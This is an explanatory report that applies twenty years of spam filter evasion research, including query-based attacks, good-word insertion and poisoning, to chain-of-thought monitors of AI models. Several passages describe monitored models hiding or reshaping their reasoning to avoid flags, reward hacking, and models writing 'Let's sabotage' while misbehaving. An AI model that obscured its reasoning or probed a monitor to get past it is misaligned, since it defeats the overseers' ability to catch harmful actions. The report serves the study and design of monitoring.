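# What the history of spam filter evasion predicts for monitors of AI reasoning

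## How spam filters and reasoning monitors work

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam (unwanted bulk messages) and legitimate mail (ham). Spammers have attacked these filters since the early 2000s, the longest record of attack on any kind of text classifier. They have reworded messages to avoid detection, sent test messages to see what gets through, and fed the filters misleading training examples.

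A reasoning monitor is a much newer kind of text classifier than a spam filter. It is a language model that reads another AI model's chain of thought (CoT) and flags signs of misbehaviour. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a task, before its final answer or action. In a short history of the method, the Stanford AI Lab traces the idea to a 2022 blog post by Tamera Lanham and the first working example to a 2023 paper by Naihin and colleagues, whose monitor read the "thoughts" and actions of an agent called AutoGPT. The term "CoT monitoring" dates from March 2025, and according to the lab, such monitors went into production about a year later.

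Spam filters have faced more than twenty years of attacks, while attacks on reasoning monitors have hardly begun. This report examines which failures the history of spam filters should lead developers of reasoning monitors to expect, and which of the old repairs will still work. The answer depends partly on how the two classifiers work, which differs more than their similar purpose suggests.

### How a filter scores an email

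SpamAssassin, a free filter from the Apache Software Foundation, has a long list of rules, each of which tests for some feature of a message. (A feature is any property of the input that a classifier uses, such as a word or a sender's address.) According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds the scores of all the rules that a message matches and marks it as spam if the total reaches a threshold, by default 5.0. Some rules have negative scores, which lower the total. For example, a message that matches rules worth 2.4, 1.9, 1.3 and −0.8 points scores 4.8 and gets through. Without the negative rule, it would score 5.6 and be marked as spam.

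A learning procedure sets the scores. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*, the 3.x versions used a perceptron, a simple neural network, to find scores that kept both false positives and false negatives low. The project publishes the rules with their scores, so anyone, including spammers, can look up how much a given feature changes a message's score.

A Bayesian filter starts without rules. It learns from messages that someone has already sorted into spam and ham, and gives each token (a word or similar scrap of text) a score between 0 and 1 according to where the token has turned up. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out the version in SpamBayes, a popular filter of this type. The raw score of a token w is

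P(w) = [N_S(w)/N_S] / [N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H]

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain w. Take a filter with 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages to learn from, and the word "meeting", which occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 200 of the ham. The word occurs in 1% of the spam and 20% of the ham, so its score is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 0.048. A word equally common in both would score 0.5. At 0.048, "meeting" is strong evidence of ham, and people who study attacks on filters call such a word a good word.

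Rare tokens need a correction. A word that has turned up only once, in a spam message, would get a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a prior guess x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the weight of the guess. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the score of the word that appears only once drops from 1 to 0.75. The score of "meeting", which appears in 210 messages, rises only from 0.048 to 0.050.

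To reach a verdict the filter combines the scores of the most telling tokens, treating each as independent of the others. It borrows a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling separate significance tests. One quantity, H, comes close to 1 when the scores taken together are high, and another, S, comes close to 1 when they are low. For n tokens,

H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ ln f(w))

where χ² stands for the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. S is the same expression with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), and the message score is I = (1 + H − S) / 2. By default SpamBayes labels a message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

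For example, a sales pitch with two tokens that each score 0.95 gets a message score of about 0.99, which is spam. Adding "meeting", which scores 0.05, to the same pitch lowers the message score to about 0.67, which is "unsure". Adding a second word with the same score as "meeting" lowers it to exactly 0.5.

Spammers have difficulty knowing which words to add. A personal filter's scores come from one user's own mail, so Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) concludes that no single word will count the same way for every recipient. An organisation that trains one filter on everybody's mail, as Nelson and colleagues assume, loses some of that variety. SpamAssassin combines scored rules with a Bayesian learner, whose result it adds to the total as one more scored rule.

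### What a reasoning monitor reads

Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for monitoring that text. About forty researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the paper in July 2025. They gave two reasons to think the models' reasoning would be worth reading.

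One reason monitoring a model's reasoning could work is mechanical. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, a type of neural network that writes text one token at a time. For each token, information passes in one direction through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it out and reads it again. The chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons, therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. If a serious act of sabotage takes that much planning, some of the planning must appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to follow it, because models learn from human writing to use words roughly as humans do.

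The other reason is that models tend to think out loud by habit, even on tasks that they could do silently. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reason is weaker, since a habit can disappear. They also concede that the mechanical argument guarantees only that some reasoning appears in the chain of thought. The incriminating part may not appear there, and a harmful act that needs little reasoning may leave no trace.

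The reasoning that models do write out can be frank because of how they are trained. In the plain form of reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for a correct final answer and ignore how it got there, so the model loses reward for announcing bad intent in its answer but not in its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" while misbehaving, and one that explained a money transfer by writing that a website had told it to make the transfer.

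A monitor can also use other information. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of how well such monitors perform, considers the prompt, the model's actions, its final output and its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs). In practice, the monitor commonly reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). An agent here is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

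A reasoning monitor is a language model, so it has no table of word scores. In the early experiments, researchers used a model less capable than the one being monitored and told it what to look for, without training it for the job. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a stronger arrangement as now typical, in which one frontier agent monitors another. In both arrangements, the features are whatever the monitoring model picks up from its instructions and the text. Developers therefore don't have to write a rule for every trick, but neither they nor attackers can look up how much a particular phrase affects the monitor's verdict.

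A monitor's output may be just a verdict or a number. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, the monitor gives each transcript a score between 0 and 1, and scores above a threshold count as flags. Developers can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of stages for checking the company's internal traffic, starting with probes on a model's activations, followed by a model that reviews transcripts, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally human review. In a system like this, a transcript flagged at an early stage may never reach a person. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag staged attacks,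 but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer.

Developers adopted reasoning monitors largely because the alternatives reveal less. A model's actions can look innocent until the damage is done, and Korbak and colleagues judged that tools for reading a network's activations directly still needed research breakthroughs to be reliable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that by April 2026 OpenAI was using reasoning monitors to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

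How well a reasoning monitor works on a given model depends on the model's monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three kinds of failure: the chain of thought leaves out the relevant information, the information is there but no reader can make sense of it, or the text is clear and the monitor still gets it wrong. Only the third resembles the usual failure of a spam filter, which always has access to the whole message.

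### Misses and false alarms

Either classifier can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of bad items that it lets through, and the false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging an item produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better classifier or better evidence can reduce both.

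The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* observes that, for most people, losing a real message is much worse than seeing spam. The manual for Apache SpamAssassin 4.0.0 accordingly calls the default of 5.0 "quite aggressive". It suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider and advises against automatically deleting anything that scores below 15.

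With a reasoning monitor, unlike a spam filter, a miss can be worse than a false alarm, since a single missed run might be an act of sabotage. A false alarm may do very little harm if the system can discard the suspicious action and have the model try again, and Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms is useful in that case. False alarms are a bigger problem when a person has to read the transcripts. METR chose the false alarm rate first, setting its monitor's threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs. If bad runs are rare, even that rate can make most flags wrong. Among 10,000 runs of which 10 are bad, a monitor that caught all 10 would also raise about 500 false alarms. Spam filters have less of this problem. In the mailboxes that Nelson and colleagues simulated, between half and three quarters of the messages were spam, and at that proportion most flags from the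 same classifier would be right.

### Kinds of attack, and where the pressure comes from

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks on learning classifiers by three distinctions. An attack may influence the training data ("causative") or exploit weaknesses in the classifier without changing it ("exploratory"). It may aim to cause misses ("integrity") or false alarms and disruption ("availability"). It may target one particular item or be indiscriminate. These choices are independent, so there are eight classes of attack. The table gives examples for the first two distinctions, all from email.

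| | Aim: misses | Aim: false alarms or disruption |
|---|---|---|
| **Influences training** | Send harmless messages built from the words of a coming spam, so that the filter learns to accept them | Put ordinary words into spam, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| **Does not influence training** | Disguise the spam or swap its telltale words for synonyms | Forge the victim's address as the sender of spam, so that bounces and complaints flood the inbox |

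Barreno and colleagues' example for the first cell is a spam message selling watches: "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" An attacker could first send a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words are present cannot tell the two apart.

Poisoning is an attack through the training data. Evasion means changing an input so that a fixed classifier no longer flags it, and a query-based attack is evasion guided by the classifier's verdicts on trial inputs. Barreno and colleagues found that the known attacks by real spammers were mostly evasion. A spammer may also want to cause false alarms, because a user whose filter keeps blocking real mail will switch it off and then see all the spam. A business might want the filter to block a competitor's bid. All these attacks exploit an assumption in ordinary machine learning, that the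 data a classifier is used on will resemble the data it was trained on. An opponent who controls some of the training data or some of the inputs can make that assumption false.

Four things can make a reasoning monitor less reliable. Users may word their requests so that a model does harm while its reasoning looks innocent. Someone may plant data that teaches the monitor or the monitored model the wrong lesson. Training can reward behaviour that goes unflagged, which favours chains of thought that look harmless, whatever the model then does. Finally, the monitored model may hide its reasoning if it can detect that a monitor will read it.

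Training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor even when no one is trying to evade the monitor, which has no obvious counterpart in email. Developers have good reasons to do some of this training. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, says that rewarding a model for sound reasoning steps may make it safer and may be the right choice even if its chain of thought becomes harder to monitor. Ordinary training can have the same effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, a model's ability to shape or leave out parts of its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

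## Mathematical models of evasion

Most known attacks by real spammers have been evasion. In 2004, computer scientists began to model evasion mathematically. They use their models to work out how much a spammer must change a message to get it past a filter, and how much the spammer must first learn about the filter. Developers of reasoning monitors face the same two questions, although most of the theorems are about much simpler classifiers.

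### A game in which each side knows the other

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter's designer. The designer gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, most of all when the filter blocks legitimate mail. In some fields, measuring each feature also reduces the designer's gain, but in email this effect is negligible. The spammer gains whenever spam gets through but loses some of that gain with every change to a message, since a heavily altered advertisement sells less.

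The filter in this game is naive Bayes, which gives each feature a score for how much more common it is in spam than in ham, adds up the scores and flags totals above a threshold. The amount by which a message exceeds the threshold is its gap. The spammer's best response is the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap:

minimise Σ W(i), subject to Σ Δ(i) ≥ gap

Here W(i) is the cost of change i, and Δ(i) is how much that change lowers the score. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, but rounding the scores makes it easy to find a close approximation. If every disguise costs more than the spammer would gain from it, the spammer sends the message unaltered.

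The designer can work out the same disguises and adjust the filter. When a message x′ arrives, the adjusted filter uses a new estimate of how likely it is to appear as spam:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

An innocent-looking message becomes suspicious if it looks just like a disguised version of some common spam. But if a message looks like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, it becomes less suspicious, because a real spammer would have done so.

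Dalvi and colleagues tried this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest of three penalties for false alarms, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 after a simulated spammer added up to 20 words to each. On those altered messages, the adjusted filter missed 93 and raised no false alarms. It did less well against a spammer who swapped words for synonyms, missing 164 messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

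These results apply to a designer who knew exactly which attack was coming. In the model, each side knows the other's costs, and the spammer knows every score in the filter. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely in practice, but they expect that each side can make a rough guess.

When the game continued for more rounds, with the spammer adding words and the filter retraining each time, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The spammer added the best good words, and retraining made them ineffective. The spammer then stopped using them, so the next retraining turned them back into good words. A designer who retrains only on the latest attacks may therefore make an earlier attack work again.

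### Learning from verdicts alone

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. In its model, the spammer knows which features the filter might use but not their weights, and learns only whether each test message passes. Anyone with an account behind the filter can find this out. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through.

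The spammer also has an ideal message, xᵃ, the one that would sell best. A linear cost function measures how far another message x departs from it:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

The number aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, so changing a product's name can have a higher cost than changing a filler word. In a uniform linear cost function, every aᵢ is 1, and the total cost is the number of words added or removed.

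The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that passes the filter. Since finding a message with exactly that cost may be too hard, Lowd and Meek also consider messages that cost at most k times the minimum. They call a set of classifiers "ACRE k-learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds such a message with polynomially many queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the lengths needed to write down the classifier and the two starting messages, so it cannot, for example, double with every added feature.

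Their theorems concern linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes filters, which flag a message when the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous, linear classifiers are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear cost functions, so the spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. The spammer minimizes cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, and can find that feature by varying one feature at a time.

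Filters usually treat words as Boolean features, either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with Boolean features are ACRE 2-learnable under uniform linear cost functions, which means a spammer can find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They also proved that determining whether a given Boolean feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete. A spammer can thus find a way past a filter with relatively few changes without being able to work out how the filter treats every word.

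### A worked example

Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores 5 or more. A spam message contains three telltale words with weights of 3, 2 and 1.5, so it scores 6.5. The spammer also has a legitimate message that consists of "thanks", with a weight of 0, and "minutes", with a weight of −2. The spammer knows none of these numbers.

The simplest test is to add the legitimate words to the spam one at a time. Adding "thanks" leaves the score at 6.5, and the filter blocks the message. Adding "minutes" as well lowers the score to 4.5, and the message passes. These two messages differ only in the word "minutes", so the spammer knows its weight is negative. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness.

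A weaker good word, with a weight of −1, would only lower the score from 6.5 to 5.5, so the filter would still block the message. To detect such a word, the spammer needs a message that the filter only just blocks. Removing the word worth 1.5 leaves a score of exactly 5, which is still blocked. Removing the word worth 2 as well lets the message through, so the spammer puts that word back. Adding any word with a negative weight will now let the message through.

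Lowd and Meek's algorithm for Boolean features works from the other end. It starts with the legitimate message and undoes its differences from the spam, keeping each step only if the result still passes:

| Step | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start with "thanks" and "minutes" | −2 | Passes |
| Restore the word worth 3 | 1 | Passes |
| Restore the word worth 2 | 3 | Passes |
| Restore the word worth 1.5 | 4.5 | Passes |
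| Remove "thanks" | 4.5 | Passes |
| Remove "minutes" | 6.5 | Blocked, so put it back |

The algorithm uses five queries to produce the original spam plus one good word. In harder cases, it also tries to replace two changes with a single new one. This step guarantees a result with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

If the spammer had removed "minutes" first, the algorithm would have ended with the spam without its 2-point word. That message also scores 4.5 and counts as one change, but if the missing word is the product's name, the message may not sell anything.

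### The Hotmail test

To test the method on real mail, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, another common linear type, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, and each blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The simulated spammer could use only one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. Lowd and Meek ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times.

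| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
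| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst result had a cost 1.5 times the minimum, below the theoretical limit of 2. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer never found a first word that changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to avoid this problem by trying a different pair of starting messages.

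Tens of thousands of test messages are a lot for one advertisement, but the algorithm was designed to be easy to analyse, not to minimise queries. In separate experiments with good words on the same mail, Lowd and Meek showed that spammers who know something about email need far fewer test messages. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because more of its features had large weights, so a few changes could change the score a lot.

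### Beyond linear filters

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a larger family of classifiers. A convex-inducing classifier divides inputs into a blocked set and a passing set, at least one of which is convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Linear filters are convex-inducing, and so are detectors that flag anything outside a sphere of normal behaviour.

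If the blocked set is convex and costs add up feature by feature, as in Lowd and Meek's linear cost function, an attacker can search for the minimum cost of evasion. The attacker picks a cost C and tests the messages that change a single feature, up or down, by an amount that costs exactly C. With D features there are 2D such messages. If the filter blocks them all, convexity implies that it blocks every message that costs C or less. If one passes, the minimum is at most C. The attacker repeats the test with higher or lower values of C to narrow the range that contains the minimum. An improved version needs on the order of L + D√L queries, where L is the number of halving steps that the desired precision requires.

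The attacker never maps the boundary between the two sets, a task that can take exponentially many queries. Keeping a classifier's workings secret therefore gives limited protection if attackers can still see its classifications.

The difficulty of evasion depends as much on how the sizes of the attacker's changes are combined as on the shape of the filter. If the total is measured as straight-line distance, many small changes together can amount to less than one large change, so the attacker has to search through combinations. Nelson and colleagues proved that, under this measure, the number of queries needed to evade a filter whose blocked set is convex grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case. By their formula, with 100 features, finding an evasion within 10% of the minimum total change could take more than 10³⁷ queries.

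There is no reason to expect a language model's verdicts to divide texts into such neat shapes, so these bounds do not carry over to reasoning monitors. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves a result that depends less on shape. If a designer can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker who sees enough of its verdicts can efficiently learn a copy by using them as training data for the same learning method. However, the theorem guarantees the copy's accuracy only on the kind of inputs the attacker has sampled, so the copy may be wrong about the unusual messages an attacker would most like to send.

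Choosing at random between two filters for each message makes an attacker's copy less accurate, but only to the extent that the filters disagree. If they disagree on 10% of messages and the designer uses each half the time, the best copy is wrong only 5% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li found that an even split is best against targeted attacks, but that always using the more accurate filter is usually better against indiscriminate ones.

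### When the filter moves first

Dalvi and colleagues' adjusted filter is a reply to a spammer who expects an ordinary one, and a spammer who has seen the adjusted filter may find a new way through. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, built that possibility into the designer's first move. In a Stackelberg game one player commits to a choice, and the other sees it before responding. The designer looks for the filter weights w that will do best after the senders have responded:

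w* ∈ argmin_w max_{D ∈ R(w)} L(w, D)

R(w) is the set of responses that are best for the senders, and L is the designer's loss. If several responses are equally good for the senders, the designer plans for the one that gives the largest L. The senders still pursue their own interests, which need not be the exact opposite of the designer's. For example, a spammer wants sales and gains nothing when the filter blocks a legitimate message.

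Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old mail and tested them on later mail from four collections. Two of their three Stackelberg filters beat standard methods on the three collections that spanned several years. On the fourth, which covered about three months, most methods did about equally well. The advantage also shrank as the training sample grew. Because the tests used mail that real senders had already written, they measured how well the filters worked as mail changed over time, not how well they would work against spammers who had studied them.

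This order of moves fits a reasoning monitor that developers set up before they train the model whose reasoning it will read. If training rewards behaviour that the monitor does not flag, training acts as the second player. However, such games are hard to solve. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard even with simple loss functions, and offers a faster method for one special case.

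### What the models leave out

All of these models have a single attacker. Dalvi and colleagues left multiple attackers to future work, and Brückner and Scheffer merged all senders, honest and dishonest, into one player. The models therefore leave out spammers copying each other's tricks, or overusing a word that filters associate with legitimate mail until it no longer helps any of them.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of how difficult an attack is in practice. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that large numbers of test messages use up resources and arouse suspicion, and that spammers respond by opening more accounts or sending more slowly. A polynomial number of queries may still be more than an email provider would tolerate.

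A spam message also has to persuade its reader, but the cost functions only add up separate changes and don't measure whether the result still reads like a sales pitch. The theory lets an attacker test any combination of features, while a spammer has to write an actual email, and some combinations match no possible email. An AI model that alters its chain of thought to get past a monitor has a similar problem, because it may still have to use the altered text as its working memory.

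The query models assume that the filter stays the same while the spammer tests it. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowing how to beat a filter today would help tomorrow if the operator keeps retraining it. Retraining is also risky because the spammer's test messages may end up in the training data. *Classifier Evasion* warns that if the operator labels them all as spam, including the harmless-looking ones, the filter may begin to block legitimate mail.

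## Laboratory attacks on trained spam filters

While some researchers worked out the theory of evasion, others tested it on real filters. In most of their experiments, they trained a filter, stopped it from learning further, altered spam that it would normally catch, and counted how many altered messages got through. The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows nothing can only add words at random. Those who know more can add common English words, words typical of legitimate mail, or words that have already worked on that filter.

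### Random words and common words

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu attacked two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They took 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public archives. They trained SpamBayes on all of them and CRM114 only on those it misclassified, as its documentation recommends. They then tried to disguise a short spam advertisement for spyware removal, which had a sender, a subject line, one sentence and a link. They added 10 to 400 words, drawn at random from either a dictionary or a list of common English words, and made 1,000 versions for each combination of number of added words and word source.

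CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes did much worse:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Adding 100 common words thus helped the spammer more than adding 400 dictionary words. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement improved detection only a little, since the filter still passed 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words.

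CRM114 probably held up because it scores sequences of words rather than single words. Paul Graham, in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, contrasts it with filters that use single words, like his own. A good word lowers the SpamBayes score wherever it appears, but adding common words pushed the advertisement's CRM114 score further towards spam. Wittel and Wu suggest that some of the random sequences resembled ones the filter had learned from spam.

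The SpamBayes result is less solid than it looks. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, objected on the filter's mailing list that the test message had almost no headers, which filters normally use as evidence. The spam and ham also came partly from different collections, so a filter could learn to tell the collections apart. When Meyer repeated the test with the public archives, SpamBayes again passed most versions with 100 common words added (781 of 1,000). When Meyer trained it on personal mail instead, it passed none as ham, although it labelled up to 90% of them "unsure". With two other ways of choosing the training messages, increasing the added words from 100 to 400 made SpamBayes more likely to call the message spam.

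Random words did even worse against POPFile, another Bayesian filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), written by POPFile's author, reports that only 0.04% of short spam messages with random words added got through.

A word chosen at random seldom makes a message look more legitimate. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, checked about 23,000 dictionary words against two filters they had trained on Hotmail messages. In both filters, the average word made a message look more like spam. Most email was spam by then, and much of that spam already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to have come from a spammer than from a legitimate sender. Common words can also make a message look more like spam. Epler (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, looked up the 100 most common English words in a personal SpamBayes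 database and found that some were very typical of spam, while few were more than slightly typical of legitimate email.

### Words typical of legitimate mail

Lowd and Meek next measured how many words an attacker would need with better lists. They rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Any set of words whose weights add up to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. By this measure, an attacker using the most frequent words in news articles, ordinary English or Usenet discussions would need 845 to 2,110 words, far too many for most advertisements.

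The attacker can sharply reduce the number of words needed by collecting spam, which is easy to do, and ranking words by how much more frequent they are in ordinary English than in spam. With a list made from 1987 Reuters news articles, 112 words were enough against the naive Bayes filter. The Reuters list was the worst choice against the maximum entropy filter, where the attacker would need 735 words. The best list for that filter came from Usenet and required 149. An attacker without feedback can't tell which list suits the filter, and may add several times more words than necessary.

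The good words of a personal filter are harder to guess, but many of them can be found on the web. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) collected uncommon words from pages where his email address appeared and found that his filter classified around 40% of them as "pure ham". These words worked less well than words found by feedback, but finding them required no test messages.

Another contributor to the same discussion, *spam classification breaker*, described a trick that spammers had used on rare occasions. They replied to a message the victim had posted to a public mailing list, kept its subject line and full text, and attached the advertisement. The victim's own words helped the spam get past the filter. But the trick requires a separate message for each recipient, and the contributor thought it made a poor sales pitch.

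### Words found by feedback

Random words can still help an attacker who finds out which ones worked. In 2004, Graham-Cumming demonstrated this on POPFile by adding random words to a short spam message, along with a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. Each time a message got through, he used its random words to train a second Bayesian filter, which learned what the first one would accept. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which would do little to get spam past most other people's filters.

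This method wastes most of its messages because the attacker learns almost nothing from a blocked one. Lowd and Meek's attacks avoid this by adding dictionary words one at a time to a message that the filter only just blocks, as in the worked example in the previous section. The quick version stops when it has enough good words. A slower version also measures the good words against words typical of spam and keeps the strongest. Lowd and Meek ran each version 100 times on each filter. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test messages were needed to find those words.

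| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best list without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest good words found | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

With feedback, these attacks took little work per spam message, because the spammer could reuse the same words to disguise any number of messages until the filter changed. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Test messages are even harder to justify against a personal filter like POPFile, which protects a single mailbox.

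As in Lowd and Meek's other Hotmail test, the maximum entropy filter was easier than naive Bayes to beat for attackers who had feedback from the filter, because its weights were larger. Its strongest good word could lower a message's score by 0.63, compared with 0.13 for naive Bayes. Yet it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes without an attack, so a filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack.

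In these experiments, the attacker reliably learns whether each test message passed the filter, which real spammers may not be able to do. Spammers can open an account behind a shared filter, but not behind a stranger's personal one. A web bug works only if the recipient's mail program loads remote images, and Graham-Cumming notes that turning off remote images stops the POPFile attack. Wittel and Wu point out that even when the image loads, the spammer learns only that something opened the message. The message may have been in the spam folder.

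### Replacing words instead of adding them

Blocks of unrelated words can themselves give spam away. In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (2007), Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing suspicious words with synonyms. They trained their own copy of SpamAssassin's Bayesian component on about 30,000 messages and used it to score each word in a spam message. If a word scored too high, their program searched WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, for a less suspicious alternative.

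The attacker in this experiment got no feedback from the target filters, so the attack could work only if those filters scored words much as the attacker's copy did. Karlberger and colleagues thought this likely because the vocabulary of spam changes slowly. In three archives from 2006, about 80% of the 100 most frequent tokens in one month were also among the top 100 in another.

The researchers tested the method on 100 spam messages from May 2007. DSPAM, a filter that relies heavily on Bayesian scoring, missed 25 of the original messages and up to 56 of the reworded ones. For the full SpamAssassin, misses rose only from 25 to 32, and for Gmail from 15 to 23. The rewording did work against SpamAssassin's Bayesian component, which gave its highest spam score to 30% of the original messages and 2% of the reworded ones. But many of the messages contained links on SpamAssassin's block lists,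 and a single listed link could add more than 10 points to a message's score, twice the total needed to mark it as spam. The rewording left these links unchanged, and the spammers needed them to make sales.

The substitutions also made the wording worse. The program replaced "link" with "nexus" and "go" with "locomote", and one diet advertisement came to promise "weight passing results". Brand names such as Viagra have no synonyms. Every message that got through the filter counted as a success, whether or not anyone would still have bought the product. Karlberger and colleagues suggest that a spammer could generate several versions and have a person choose the ones that sound reasonable.

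### Neural filters

Newer filters use neural networks, which can consider a word's context. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six such filters. Without an attack, each correctly classified between 97% and 99% of messages in a collection of email from the energy company Enron. The attacker used one filter to score individual words, then altered the most telling ones and tried the altered messages on all six.

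Replacing telltale words with synonyms barely worked, partly because many of the words had no synonyms, and every filter stayed above 93% accuracy. Deleting the words worked much better, lowering accuracy to between 65% and 86%. Inserting extra letters into them lowered it to between 64% and 85%. About half of the test messages were spam, so a filter that let everything through would have had around 50% accuracy. However, deleting telltale words can defeat the spammer's purpose, because they are often the words that say what an advertisement is selling.

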